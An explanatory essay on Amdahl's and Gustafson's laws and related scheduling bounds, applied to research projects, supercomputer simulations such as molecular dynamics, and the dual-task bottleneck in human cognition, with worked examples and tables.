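# Amdahl's and Gustafson's laws applied to thinking, research and planning

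## The two laws, and how to measure what must be done in order

Amdahl's law and Gustafson's law are formulas from computer engineering that relate the number of processors sharing a job to the gain over a single processor. Amdahl's law gives a limit on how much sooner extra processors can finish a given job, because some of the job has to be done in order and extra processors can't shorten that part. Gustafson's law covers the case in which people use the extra processors to do a larger job in the same time, and there the gain has no limit. Engineers wrote both laws for machines, but the workers in the formulas can also be members of a research group or running copies of a language model.

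As with computing, we can ask how much of a proof, a plan or a research programme must be done one step after another, and how much several workers can do at once. It seems that helpers couldn't shorten an argument in which every line depends on the one before, while fifty of them could probably share a list of fifty experiments. To measure this, we need two definitions. The speedup of a job is the time one worker needs to do it divided by the time N workers need. The serial fraction is the share of the one-worker time spent on work that can't be divided among workers.

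### Amdahl's ceiling

Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, disputed the claim, made for more than a decade, that the single computer had reached its limits and that real advances would come only from joining many computers together. About 40% of the instructions executed in production work were "data management housekeeping", a share that had barely changed in ten years, and this housekeeping appeared to be sequential. A dedicated installation might halve it, but he thought it highly improbable that anyone could cut it to a third. Halving the 40% caps the speedup at five, and cutting it to a third caps the speedup a little above seven, so he put the upper limit at five to seven times the speed of sequential processing. He added that real physical problems are hard to divide because they have irregular boundaries and uneven interiors, and their effects spread at different rates. He estimated that this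 would slow a parallel machine by another factor of roughly three to ten.

The paper has no equations, as the editors who reprinted it in 2007 point out. Later writers supplied the formula. Let s be the serial fraction and let one worker take time 1. N workers still spend s on the serial part and share out the remaining 1 − s, so they need s + (1 − s)/N, and the speedup is

S = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

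As N grows, the second term approaches zero and S approaches 1/s. With a serial fraction of 10%, ten workers give a speedup of 5.3, a hundred give 9.2, and a million give just under 10. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel speed is wasted unless sequential speed rises by nearly as much.

The same algebra applies when a speedup doesn't come from adding workers. If some tasks become k times as fast and s now stands for the share of the original time spent on the unchanged tasks, the overall speedup is 1/(s + (1 − s)/k). Saylor Academy's course material states the law in this form. Sun, Chen and Byna, in *Scalable Computing in the Multicore Era*, likewise read Amdahl's original point as a limit on any improvement that affects only part of a system. A researcher who spends half the week writing code and gets a tool that makes coding ten times as fast works 1.8 times as fast overall.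 An infinitely fast tool would raise that to 2.

### Gustafson's reply

Gustafson and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories had just measured speedups above 1,000 on a machine with 1,024 processors when he wrote *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988). He objected to the assumption in Amdahl's formula that the job stays the same size. He argued that hardly anyone outside academic research runs a fixed problem on more and more processors. People with a more powerful machine choose a finer grid or more time steps, until the run again fills the time they are willing to wait. It is therefore more realistic to hold the running time constant and let the job grow.

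Let s' be the share of that running time that goes to the serial part, measured on the run with N workers. A lone worker would need s' for the serial part and N times 1 − s' for everything else. The scaled speedup, which is the time one worker would need for the larger job divided by the time the N workers need, comes to

S = s' + (1 − s')N

This formula, which Gustafson credits to a Sandia colleague, E. Barsis, is linear in N. With s' at 10% and a hundred workers, it gives a speedup of 90.1, whereas Amdahl's formula with s at 10% gave 9.2.

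The two results look contradictory only because their serial percentages are fractions of different run times. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* (Shi, 1996) gives an example. A program runs for ten seconds on ten processors. It does serial work for six of those seconds and keeps all ten processors busy for the other four. A single processor would have needed 6 + 40 = 46 seconds, so the speedup is 4.6. The six serial seconds are 60% of the parallel run but only 13% of the single-processor run. Gustafson's formula with 0.6 gives 4.6, and so does Amdahl's formula with 0.13. The dispute starts when someone puts 0.6 into Amdahl's formula and gets 1.6, which makes the actual speedup of 4.6 appear to break the law.

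The conversion between the two fractions is

s = s' / (s' + (1 − s')N)

Substituting this into Amdahl's formula reduces the denominator to 1/(s' + (1 − s')N), which gives Gustafson's formula. Shi concludes that there is one law in two formulations, blames the confusion on percentages, and advises people to work with times instead. That is good advice, but the identity does not make the laws interchangeable as predictions. *Parallel Programming Theoretical Speedup Laws* (Nicolescu, 2019) explains that Amdahl fixes the size of the job, while Gustafson fixes the time. If s' stays at 10% while the number of workers rises from ten to a hundred, s drops from 1.1% to 0.11%, because the job has grown but its serial part has not. Amdahl's law suits someone who needs one particular proof by Friday, while Gustafson's suits a laboratory that wants to screen as many compounds as it can by then.

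Plenty of cases lie in between. Sun and colleagues give a formula for them, in which the divisible part of the job grows by a factor G:

S = (s + (1 − s)G) / (s + (1 − s)G/N)

Amdahl's law is the case G = 1, and Gustafson's is the case G = N. In computing, memory usually limits how large G can get. In research, the corresponding limit would be the number of further experiments worth running.

Gustafson's straight line also depends on the serial part staying the same size as the job grows. He offered this as a first approximation, with program loading and input and output in mind, where it is plausible. Nicolescu warns that the sequential part may well grow with the problem, though perhaps more slowly than the rest. This is a serious concern for thinking, because somebody has to read what all the extra workers produce.

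### Work, span and Brent's bound

Most jobs consist of steps that each wait for certain other steps. A serial fraction simplifies this structure into two parts, one that can't be divided among workers and one that can be divided without limit. Two other numbers capture most of what matters about such a job. Its work, T1, is the total time all the steps would take one worker. Its span, T∞, is the length of the longest chain of steps that each wait for the one before. Project managers call this chain the critical path, and its length is the time the job would take with unlimited workers.

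Chen (2025), in the MIT lecture *Scheduling Theory and Parallel Loops*, gives two lower limits on the time N workers need to finish. They need at least T1/N, because they must do all the work between them, and at least T∞, the time the longest chain takes. The speedup therefore never exceeds T1/T∞, the average parallelism, which is the average amount of work available per step of that chain.

How close to these limits can workers get? Brent, in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*, answered this in 1974 with a lemma whose proof takes a few lines. Suppose that every step takes one unit of time and that unlimited workers would finish in T∞ rounds. N workers can go through the same rounds in the same order. A round of w steps costs them w/N units, rounded up to a whole number, and the rounding adds at most (N − 1)/N. Summed over all the rounds, that makes at most T1/N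 + T∞(N − 1)/N, or, with the terms rearranged,

T_N ≤ (T1 − T∞)/N + T∞

In words, the workers can share everything off the longest chain, and then they have the longest chain to get through.

Chen proves a slightly looser version that needs no master plan. The workers follow one rule, which is that nobody stands idle while a step is ready to start. All N workers are busy in at most T1/N rounds. In every other round somebody is idle, so the workers must be doing every available step, and the longest remaining chain gets shorter by one step. That can happen in at most T∞ rounds, so the total is at most T1/N + T∞. Even the best possible schedule takes at least as long as each of these two terms, so the rule never takes more than twice the best possible time. When the steps and their dependencies are given, choosing more cleverly who does what next can therefore gain a factor of two at most,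 while shortening the chain can gain far more. Both proofs leave out the time spent on communication, and Brent says so at the outset.

### A project of ninety days

Suppose a researcher spends 2 days framing a question, runs 8 experiments of 5 days each, spends 3 days on analysis, runs 8 more 5-day experiments based on that analysis, and writes for 5 days. The work is 2 + 40 + 3 + 40 + 5 = 90 days. The longest chain of dependent steps is the framing, one experiment from the first round, the analysis, one experiment from the second round, and the writing, so the span is 2 + 5 + 3 + 5 + 5 = 20 days. The average parallelism is 90/20 = 4.5, so adding colleagues can make the project at most 4.5 times faster.

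Amdahl's formula gives a different ceiling on the speedup. Framing, analysis and writing take 10 of the 90 days, so the serial fraction is 1/9 and the ceiling is 9. This is twice the true ceiling, because the formula assumes that the 80 days of experiments can be split into pieces of any size, whereas each experiment in this project takes five days however many people work on it. The table compares the formula with the calendar, assuming that each experiment stays with one worker.

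| Workers | Days by Amdahl's formula | Days in fact | Days by Brent's bound, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 55 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 37.5 |
| 8 | 20 | 20 | 28.8 |
| 16 | 15 | 20 | 24.4 |
| 80 | 11 | 20 | 20.9 |

The formula is exact for two, four or eight workers, but beyond eight it predicts further savings that are impossible to achieve. A serial fraction that fits a small team well can therefore be badly misleading for a large one.

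The figure of 9 is the correct ceiling on the gain from faster experiments, but not from more experimenters, because faster steps shorten the span and extra workers don't. If new equipment ran each experiment ten times faster, a lone researcher would finish in 10 + 8 = 18 days, a fivefold gain. If experiments were instantaneous, the project would take 10 days, a ninefold gain.

Serial speed, meaning how fast one worker gets through steps that must be done in order, matters more the larger the team is. This is the main point of Amdahl's advice to match parallel speed with sequential speed. A tool that makes framing, analysis and writing ten times faster shortens the project from 90 days to 81 for the lone researcher, and from 20 days to 11 for a team of eight.

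If the project grows so that 80 workers run 80 experiments in each round, it still takes 20 days. One worker would need 2 + 400 + 3 + 400 + 5 = 810 days, so the scaled speedup is 40.5. Gustafson's formula gives the same result. The serial part takes 10 of the 20 days, so s' is 0.5 and the speedup is 0.5 + 0.5 × 80 = 40.5. Eighty people can therefore be useful if the owners want a bigger project, even though the original could not go more than 4.5 times faster.

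That "if" matters, because three days of analysis now have to cover 80 experiments instead of 8. If the analysis takes ten times as long and one person still does it, the project lasts 47 days, one worker would need 837, and the scaled speedup falls to 17.8. Gustafson's measure also counts all work equally, whether or not the experiments are worth running. If only 16 experiments a round are worth running, the work is 170 days and the scaled speedup is 8.5, whether the laboratory employs 16 people or 80.

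### When workers slow each other down

So far the workers have cost each other nothing. In practice they incur a coordination cost: time that goes to dividing, communicating, waiting and merging, and that a lone worker would not spend. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, extends Amdahl's formula to include it:

S = N / (1 + σ(N − 1) + κN(N − 1))

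The coefficient σ stands for contention, the time workers spend queueing for something that only one of them can use at once. The coefficient κ stands for coherency, the time it takes to bring everybody's copy of the data back into agreement when workers exchange it in pairs. Ten workers form 45 pairs and thirty form 435, which is why this term grows with the square of N. With κ at zero the formula is Amdahl's law, with σ as the serial fraction. With any κ above zero the curve reaches a peak at

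N_peak = √((1 − σ)/κ)

and beyond it every additional worker makes the job slower. Take σ = 0.1 and κ = 0.001, values chosen only for illustration. The peak comes at 30 workers, with a speedup of 6.3. A hundred workers manage 4.8, exactly what nine workers manage. Under Amdahl's law a surplus worker is merely useless, but here the same worker does harm. Gunther compares the pairwise term to Brooks's law, the software engineers' rule that adding people to a late project makes it later. In a talk that Gunther, in *How to Quantify Scalability*, summarises, the setting is a kitchen, where experienced cooks lose time in group conferences and in private explanations to the new ones.

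It is less clear how far to trust this formula for people. Gunther gives it a mechanism by proving that it describes a definite queueing model, in which machines break down and wait for one repairman, who slows down as the queue lengthens. In practice, though, the two coefficients come from fitting the curve to measurements (he asks for at least half a dozen), and he acknowledges that a bad value does not show what to fix. The squared term in the formula comes from exchange between pairs. A group whose members all write in one shared notebook, or report through team leaders, does not exchange everything in pairs, so its peak may lie elsewhere or not exist.

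The repairman model also helps explain Amdahl's law. Suppose ten researchers each work alone for nine hours and then need one hour with the same supervisor. If they all turn up together, and nobody goes back to work until the supervisor has seen everyone, a cycle takes 19 hours and the group produces 5.3 times what one researcher would. Amdahl's formula gives the same result for a serial fraction of 10%. Gunther shows that the law corresponds to this synchronised worst case and that workers can beat it by spreading out their requests. If the ten researchers stagger their appointments, nobody waits and they produce ten times as much as one. An eleventh would add nothing, because the supervisor's day is full. The ceiling of 1/σ, here ten, applies under both schedules, but the schedule determines how close ten people get to it.

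### Where the order comes from

The laboratory could remove the bottleneck of the supervisor's hour by hiring a second supervisor. Other waiting is harder to remove, and it helps to distinguish whether work must be done in order because of the organisation, the method or the problem itself.

Organisations force work to be done in order when they require sign-offs, rely on a single instrument or have people whom everyone must consult. If the laboratory in the ninety-day project had only one apparatus, the sixteen experiments would have to run one by one, and eight workers would need the full 90 days, even though nothing about the scientific question requires that order. acolyer's *Applying the Universal Scalability Law to organisations* applies Gunther's formula to growing companies by analogy, without measurement. It advises leaders to delegate and to limit the number of people involved in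 each decision, which is easy to try.

When steps must be done in order only because of the method, another method can remove that constraint. Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (1995), in *Limits to Parallel Computation*, use sorting as their example. One way to sort a list in parallel is to have each processor sort a share of it, then merge the sorted shares two by two. A single processor does the last merge, which runs through the entire list, so adding processors beyond a modest number hardly helps. Another way is to compare every pair of items at once, with a processor for each pair, then count how many others each item should come after and move it straight to its place. This takes a million processors for a thousand items, but the span grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, which is about ten for a thousand items, rather than with the length itself.

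Even the layout of the data can force work to be done in order. Teaching material from the University of Washington uses the example of finding the smallest number in a tree, a branching data structure. If the tree is a single chain, the span equals the work, and parallel processors don't speed up the search. In a balanced tree, they can find the smallest of 1,024 numbers in ten rounds of comparisons.

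The ninety-day project has an order of this kind too. The second round of experiments waits for the analysis because the analysis picks the eight worth running. Suppose it picks them from forty candidates. A laboratory with 48 workers could run all forty alongside the first eight and throw away the results it doesn't need. The span would drop from 20 days to 15, but the work would rise from 90 days to 250. People sometimes accept that much extra work to finish sooner. The correct speedup is 90/15 = 6, not 250/15 = 16.7, because a lone researcher would never have run the other thirty-two experiments. Shi likewise insists that a parallel program be compared with the best one-worker method. A slow sorting method that compares every item with every other makes about a tenth as many comparisons once the list is cut into ten parts, even on one processor. Anyone who credits that saving to parallelism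 will report an impossible speedup.

The remaining order belongs to the problem itself, and no method would remove it. Computer scientists study this order by sorting problems into classes. A problem is in the class P if one processor can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. It is also in the smaller class NC if many processors can solve it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of the input size, while the number of processors grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. For an input of a million items, the logarithm is about twenty, so a large but realistic number of processors can solve an NC problem, such as putting a list in order, with almost no waiting.

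Whether every problem in P also lies in NC is an open question. Greenlaw and colleagues believe the answer is no, and the evidence comes from P-complete problems. Any problem in P can be translated into any P-complete problem by a highly parallel procedure, so a fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would give a fast parallel method for everything in P. The standard example, which Duke University uses in its teaching, is the circuit value problem, which asks for the output of a network of logic gates given its inputs. Each gate has to wait for the gates that feed it, so a deep network seems to require working through it layer by layer. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Parallel complexity theory* argues that failing to find a parallel method for one problem may just be bad luck, but that linking the problem to every other stubborn problem in P is a much more convincing argument.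 This is not a proof, because it still relies on the long failure to find such a method.

An inherently serial problem, in this sense, is one that people believe no method can solve much faster with any reasonable number of processors. Greenlaw and colleagues imagine a company whose design program needs n³ steps for a specification of n words. At a microsecond a step, a specification of 15,000 words takes about a month. A parallel method that needed n² steps would finish in under four minutes, which would be very useful to the company but still far slower than NC requires. The theory is also about the worst case, and a P-complete problem can have many instances that divide easily, such as circuits that are wide and shallow. It applies only to problems with an exact statement and an input of definite size. Nobody has shown that finding a new drug or planning a campaign is P-complete, and it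 is not clear what such a claim would mean.

In research and planning, an observed delay is rarely good evidence about the problem itself. Shi notes that a serial fraction measured with a stopwatch includes communication, waiting and data access as well as the steps that had to go in order, and that the law does not help separate them. Counting instructions excludes those overheads, but the predicted speedup may then never match the measured one. A laboratory that times its own projects has the same difficulty. Its records will show that the second round of experiments began after the analysis, but not whether the analysis was indispensable, was a way to avoid running all forty candidates, or was late because the only person who could do it was on holiday.

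## Simulation on supercomputers: larger problems and longer simulated times

Gustafson used physical simulations to argue for his law, but they also include one of the clearest cases where it is of little help. A simulation divides space into many small parts and time into many short steps. Processors can work on different parts of space at once, but each time step starts from the result of the previous one. How much extra processors help therefore depends on whether the scientist wants to simulate a larger system or a longer time.

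### The Sandia measurements

In the mid-1980s Alan Karp of IBM offered $100 to anyone who could run a practical program 200 times faster on a parallel machine than on a single processor. Denning (1988), in *Speeding Up Parallel Processing*, points out that Amdahl's law limits speedup to 200 when the serial fraction is half a percent. A group at Sandia National Laboratories collected the money in March 1988, with speedups above 500.

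The Sandia machine, an NCUBE/ten, had 1,024 processors, each with its own 512 kilobytes of memory. The processors shared data only by sending messages, and starting a message took as long as a few dozen arithmetic operations. *Development of Parallel Methods for a 1024-Processor Hypercube* (Gustafson, Montry and Benner, 1988) describes the three programs they ran on it. One simulated a surface wave striking a barrier, one simulated an unstable gas flow rolling up into vortices, and one calculated how a beam bends under a load. Each processor took a patch of the region, updated it, exchanged edge data with its four neighbours and began the next round.

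The group measured each program's fixed-size speedup by spreading a job that just fitted on one processor over all 1,024. They measured its scaled speedup by running a larger job in which each processor's share was as big as the entire first job.

| Program | Fixed job, one processor | Fixed job, 1,024 processors | Fixed-size speedup | Larger job, one processor (estimate) | Scaled speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
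| Surface waves | 12,780 s | 20 s | 637 | 5 months | 1,020 |
| Unstable fluid flow | 111,098 s | 214 s | 519 | 3.6 years | 1,009 |
| Beam stress | 16,278 s | 32 s | 502 | 20 years | 1,019 |

No single processor had enough memory to run the larger jobs, so the group estimated their one-processor times. It measured how much of each processor's time went to communication and waiting, and counted the rest as useful.

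Gustafson's short note gives slightly different scaled speedups of 1,021 for the beam, 1,020 for the waves and 1,016 for the fluid, with serial fractions of 0.4 to 0.8%. Amdahl's formula predicts speedups of only 201 for a fraction of 0.4% and 112 for 0.8%, so the reported speedups seem to exceed the predictions by a factor of five to nine. The note defines the serial fraction as a share of one-processor time, but the percentages fit the results only as shares of the parallel run time, a confusion that Shi later described. As shares of one-processor time, they are about four and eight millionths, for which Amdahl's formula gives 1,020 and 1,016.

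The fixed-size results are the better test of Amdahl's pessimism. They imply serial fractions of 0.06 to 0.1%, when people often said that scientific programs had several percent. Even that small fraction came mostly from dividing the job into tiny pieces. The wave program took 20 seconds instead of the ideal 12.5. Of the 7.5 seconds lost, 4.2 were lost because each processor had only 6 by 6 grid points, and the program's loops ran less efficiently on so few. Messages took another 2.6 seconds, and loading and output took 0.7.

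Better methods had already removed much of the apparent need to do steps in order. Loading a program into 1,024 processors one at a time takes 83 times as long as having each processor that gets a copy pass it on to others. Reorganising the data in the fluid program cut exchanges with neighbouring processors from over 400 per time step to 48.

### The objection that no law had been broken

Newspapers reported a breakthrough and suggested that the Sandia group had disproved a basic law of computing. In May 1988 Denning replied that researchers in the field were not surprised. He derived both kinds of speedup from Amdahl's law.

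To illustrate his algebra, suppose a full patch takes one processor 200 units of time per step, and exchanging edges takes 1 unit however many processors there are. If P processors share a single patch, each step takes 200/P + 1 units, so the speedup always stays below 200. If every processor has a full patch, each step takes 201 units, while one processor would need 200P units to do the same work. The speedup is then P/1.005, which is nearly the ideal P and comes to 1,019 on the Sandia machine.

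Denning also doubted that all scientific problems would scale this way. Grid problems scale unusually well because every patch needs the same amount of work and exchanges data only with its neighbours. His counterexample is a program that finds outlines in a picture. Processors can search separate pieces of the picture at once, but when they join the outlines across pieces, the processors whose pieces contain few outlines have nothing to do.

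The Sandia group's tables show a further limit. The group kept the number of time steps constant as the wave grid grew, but a finer grid needs shorter steps. The largest grid was 32 times finer in each direction than the one that fitted on a single processor. Both runs took about three and a half hours, but the larger one covered only 1/32 of the physical time. Covering the same physical time would have taken nearly five days. With both the physical time and the running time unchanged, the grid could have been only about ten times finer in each direction, because the total work grows with the cube of the refinement.

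The beam program has a similar problem. It corrects its answer repeatedly, and the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to the fineness of the grid. The largest beam job needed more than a week and was the only one that Gustafson and colleagues did not run to the end. The thousandfold speedup is real, since a single processor would have needed all those rounds too. But the assumption that a bigger job takes the same time holds only for each individual round.

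### Five hundred billion steps

Molecular dynamics, the simulation of molecules atom by atom, has much more trouble with long simulated times. The program calculates the force on every atom, moves all the atoms slightly and repeats. According to *Multi-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (2024), each step has to be a fraction of the period of the fastest vibration. A carbon-hydrogen bond vibrates about once every ten femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), so steps usually last one or two femtoseconds. Protein folding and many other events that biologists want to watch take microseconds to milliseconds. At two femtoseconds per step, simulating a millisecond takes 5 × 10¹¹ steps, and each depends on the positions from the previous step.

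Large machines can simulate billions of atoms by dividing them among processors, but the processors must still finish each step before starting the next. Doijade, Alekseenko and colleagues (2025), in *Redesigning GROMACS Halo Exchange*, report that GROMACS, a widely used program, needs 100 to 200 microseconds per step at its fastest on several graphics processors. At that pace, a simulated millisecond takes between one and a half and just over three years. Other fields can use a larger machine for a larger problem or a finer grid, but most molecular simulations can't, because the model has nothing finer than an atom, and the protein under study and the water around it usually contain only tens or hundreds of thousands of atoms.

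A simulation of fixed size eventually has too few atoms to divide among more processors. *Scaling Molecular Dynamics with ab initio Accuracy to 149 Nanoseconds per Day* (2024) describes a simulation of 540,000 copper atoms with forces of nearly quantum-mechanical accuracy. Going from 768 computers to 12,000, almost sixteen times as many, made it about ten times faster. By then there was less than one atom per processor core on average. Some cores had two atoms, so the others had to wait for them to finish, and adding computers would have left more cores idle. At 149 nanoseconds a day, simulating a millisecond would still take eighteen years.

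### Making each step faster, or longer

One response is to build a machine that completes each step as quickly as possible. *Millisecond-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations on Anton* (Shaw, Dror and colleagues, 2009) presented a computer that D. E. Shaw Research had designed solely for molecular dynamics. Its chips use fixed circuits to calculate the forces between pairs of atoms, and messages between chips take tens of nanoseconds, compared with microseconds on ordinary clusters. A step that took 88.5 milliseconds on one conventional core took 15.4 microseconds on 512 Anton chips. The machine simulated 1,031 microseconds of a small protein's motion, while the longest comparable published simulation had covered 10 microseconds.

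Anton's designers achieved part of the gain by accepting more work in exchange for a shorter span. The program calculates forces between nearby atoms pair by pair and handles distant ones together on a mesh, and its users can move the boundary between the two. Widening the pairwise region and coarsening the mesh doubled the time per step on a conventional core but cut it from 39.2 to 15.4 microseconds on Anton, because pairs are easy to divide among circuits and the mesh calculation requires a lot of communication.

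Anton 3, the current generation, simulates a million atoms at 100 microseconds a day on 512 chips, according to Shaw and Moraes (*Anton 3*, 2021). At that rate, a simulated millisecond takes ten days, and each two-femtosecond step takes about 1.7 microseconds to compute. They claim it is over 100 times faster than any other available supercomputer. In 2024 the chip maker Cerebras claimed to have beaten Anton 3 by 20% with a single very large chip, but it had not yet extended its work to biological molecules.

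Even here, the size of the simulated system has grown more easily than the simulated time. In the designers' own comparison, *The Anton 3 ASIC* (Adams, Batson and colleagues, 2021) lists 460 atoms per chip for the first Anton and 110,000 for the third, about 240 times as many. The advertised rate rose from 15 simulated microseconds a day to 100, though the newer figure is for a system too large for the first machine. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center has offered researchers a 64-chip Anton 3 since April 2025, and its *National Anton Resource for Biomolecular Simulation* sets a minimum of 100,000 atoms. *Anton 3 Capabilities and Enhanced Sampling* (Mackenzie, Robinson-Mosher and de Waal, 2025) puts the best range at 500,000 to 6 million.

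Another way to shorten the chain is to make each step cover more time. Treating groups of atoms as single grains can extend the simulated time more than a hundredfold, but it requires working out new forces between the grains. *Learning Hamiltonian Flow Maps* (2026) instead trains a model to take longer steps. Each step takes 2.1 milliseconds to compute, however much time it covers. With nine-femtosecond steps, the model simulates 378.5 nanoseconds a day on one graphics processor, compared with 148.9 for the fastest conventional model tested. The test molecule was aspirin, however, which is much smaller than a protein.

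### Many short runs

Molecules often spend a long time near one arrangement, then slip quickly into another. While a molecule is trapped, its chance of escaping in the next instant doesn't depend on how long it has been there. If it stays for a microsecond on average, the first escape among a thousand copies running side by side will come after about a nanosecond. By then the copies have simulated a microsecond in total, about what a single copy would have needed. With a million copies, the first escape would come after about a picosecond (a thousandth of a nanosecond). In a solid, a copy's motion takes roughly that long to become independent of its starting position, so adding more copies would gain little.

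ParSplice, a method that Perez and colleagues published in 2016, builds one long history out of many short ones. In *ParSplice*, Swinburne (2024) describes how thousands of processors simulate short segments. Each segment begins and ends with the atoms staying in some arrangement long enough that their later motion no longer depends on how they got there. The program can therefore join any segment that ends in arrangement A to any segment that starts in A. It has to predict which arrangements the long history will visit, and segments that it never uses are wasted work. In solids that keep returning to the same few arrangements, ParSplice has produced microsecond histories with almost no waste. The program has much less to predict from when a molecule keeps moving into new arrangements.

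Researchers can also avoid simulating the long history. They use the short runs to estimate how often each arrangement leads to each of the others, and calculate the long-run behaviour from this table of estimates, called a Markov state model.

Short, independent runs like these are so easy to divide among processors that engineers have hesitated to count them as parallel computing. Karp (1988), a judge of the prize that the Sandia group won, writes in *Gordon Bell Awards* that the judges might have disqualified a rival program with a speedup of 458 if its processors had barely needed to interact. This isn't a problem for a chemist who wants to know how often a molecule escapes. But short runs don't entirely remove the need for fast steps, because each run must still be long enough to contain the event. Doijade and colleagues say that GROMACS users routinely combine many runs and still need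 faster steps.

### Guessing ahead and correcting

Parallel-in-time methods start calculating later parts of a simulation before the earlier parts are finished. The best-known is parareal, which Lions, Maday and Turinici proposed in 2001. It divides the simulated period into N slices, one per processor, and uses a fast, rough solver and a slow, accurate one.

The cheap solver first runs through the whole period in order and supplies a rough starting state for each slice. All the processors then run the accurate solver on their own slices at the same time. The end of one slice won't quite match the start of the next, so another cheap pass carries the corrections forward:

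new U(n+1) = C(new U(n)) + F(old U(n)) − C(old U(n))

U(n) is the state at the start of slice n, C is the result of running the fast solver across a slice, and F is the result of running the accurate one. The processors repeat the accurate runs from the new starting states until those states stop changing.

The first slice is right after one round, because its starting state was known all along. After two rounds the first two are right, and so on. N rounds are therefore certain to reproduce the ordinary serial result, but by then the processors have saved no time. The method pays only if a few rounds are enough. If the accurate solver takes 1 unit of time per slice, the cheap one takes c, and K rounds of correction are needed, the speedup is

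S = N / (K + (K + 1)Nc)

The speedup is always less than N/K. With 100 slices and a coarse solver a thousand times faster than the accurate one, four rounds give a speedup of 22 and twenty rounds give 4.5. The coarse solver also has to work through the slices in order, so the speedup cannot exceed 1/((K + 1)c), however many slices there are. For four rounds, that limit is 200.

The number of rounds depends on whether errors shrink or grow. When heat spreads through a metal bar, small errors die away, so a rough guess is soon good enough. In a chaotic system, they grow exponentially. If they grow tenfold every picosecond and the fast, rough solver is off by one part in a million at the start, its guess is useless after six picoseconds, and every processor with a later slice computes accurately from the wrong starting point. The correct part of the simulation then advances by only a few slices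 per round, so a longer simulation needs proportionally more rounds and the speedup stops growing.

Atoms in a liquid or a protein move chaotically, so parareal is a poor way to reproduce one particular long path. ParSplice instead produces a path that the molecule could equally well have taken, which is enough to find out how fast a protein folds.

### Breadth or length

These cases suggest checking whether the extra value in a job that might get more workers lies in breadth, meaning more tasks side by side at each stage, or in length, meaning more stages one after another. A job with L stages and w equal tasks in each has work wL and span L. Twice as many workers can handle twice the breadth in the same time, as in Gustafson's law, but doubling the length doubles the time however many workers there are. If a simulation runs for twice as many steps, the speedup stays the same because the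 one-worker time and the N-worker time both double. A long simulation can therefore take years even on a machine a thousand times faster than one processor.

A seed company can compare more varieties this summer by planting more fields, but to breed ten successive generations it needs faster-growing plants. Many jobs need both breadth and speed, and adding breadth can make the job longer, as the finer wave grid did.

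When the value lies in a longer sequence of stages, whether work on them can overlap depends on how much of each stage's result the next stage uses. A stage that needs the exact result has to wait for it. If the stage depends only on which of a few situations the earlier one ends in, workers can start on all of those situations early, as the laboratory in the ninety-day project could with its forty candidate experiments.

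## One person doing two tasks at once

People do even very simple tasks partly one after the other, including unrelated tasks where neither needs the other's result. Psychologists study this by giving a person two signals in quick succession, each with its own response. The person might say "high" or "low" when a tone sounds and press one of two keys when a letter appears. The experimenter varies the gap between the signals and times each response from its own signal.

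If the gap between the two signals is long, the second response is as quick as it would be alone. As the gap shrinks, the second response slows down, while the first often stays about the same. Pashler (1994), in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*, traces the discovery to Telford, who in 1931 named the delay the psychological refractory period, by analogy with the time a neuron needs to recover after firing. At short gaps, taking a millisecond off the gap often adds almost a millisecond to the second response time, so the second response comes at about the same moment however early its signal arrives.

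The delay can reach half a second or more. *Inter-Individual Differences in Executive Functions Predict Multitasking Performance* calculates that this would add about seven metres to the braking distance of a car at 30 miles an hour. Pashler reports the same delay when people respond with a hand and a foot, or with a hand and their eyes, so clumsy fingers aren't the cause. Surprise about the timing isn't the cause either, at least in tasks that involve a choice, because there the delay persists when the gap between the signals never varies and nearly vanishes when the first signal needs no response.

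### One choice at a time

Welford in 1952, and later Pashler, attributed the delay to a central bottleneck. In this model each task has three stages: perceiving the signal, choosing the response and carrying it out. A person can perceive one signal while choosing or carrying out the response to another, but can choose only one response at a time.

Suppose that perception takes 100 milliseconds, choice 150 and response 100, so either task alone takes 350. The second signal comes 50 milliseconds after the first. Counting from the first signal, the person chooses the first response between 100 and 250 milliseconds. They have perceived the second signal by 150, but can't start choosing the second response until 250. That choice lasts until 400 and the response until 500. The second task therefore ends 450 milliseconds after its own signal instead of 350. In general, the delay is 150 milliseconds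 minus the gap between the signals, and it disappears once the gap reaches 150.

If both signals arrive together, the person finishes both tasks in 500 milliseconds instead of the 700 needed to do one after the other, which is 1.4 times as fast. For N tasks started together, the total is 200 + 150N milliseconds instead of 350N, so ten tasks take 1,700 milliseconds instead of 3,500. The speedup can't exceed 350/150, or about 2.3, however many tasks there are. This is Amdahl's limit for a serial fraction of 43%. A larger job, Gustafson's way to get past the limit, doesn't work here because every extra task adds another choice to the queue.

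### Lengthening one stage

An experimenter can test the model by making one stage longer, for instance by dimming a signal or by pairing signals with keys in a less natural way. The table gives the model's predictions when one stage in the example takes 40 milliseconds longer.

| Stage made 40 ms longer | First response | Second response, gap of 50 ms | Second response, gap of 500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
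| None | 350 ms | 450 ms | 350 ms |
| First task: perception or choice | 390 ms | 490 ms | 350 ms |
| First task: response | 390 ms | 450 ms | 350 ms |
| Second task: perception | 350 ms | 450 ms | 390 ms |
| Second task: choice or response | 350 ms | 490 ms | 390 ms |

The most distinctive prediction is that dimming the second signal doesn't delay the response to it at the short gap. The person has to wait 100 milliseconds before choosing that response anyway, and the extra time needed to perceive the signal fits within that wait. Pashler compares this to a bank with one teller. A customer who looks for a form while waiting is served no later, but a customer with a complicated request delays everyone behind them.

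Researchers have run this kind of test in hundreds of studies, according to *Pseudo‐mechanistic Explanations in Psychology and Cognitive Neuroscience*, and the main finding is that choosing a response is the stage that gets overloaded. *Pseudo‐mechanistic Explanations* also criticizes the field for sorting effects into stages without explaining why choosing should be more limited than seeing or moving. The criticism seems fair, because the tests show where the queue forms but not why, so we can't use them to work out which other kinds of thinking must join it.

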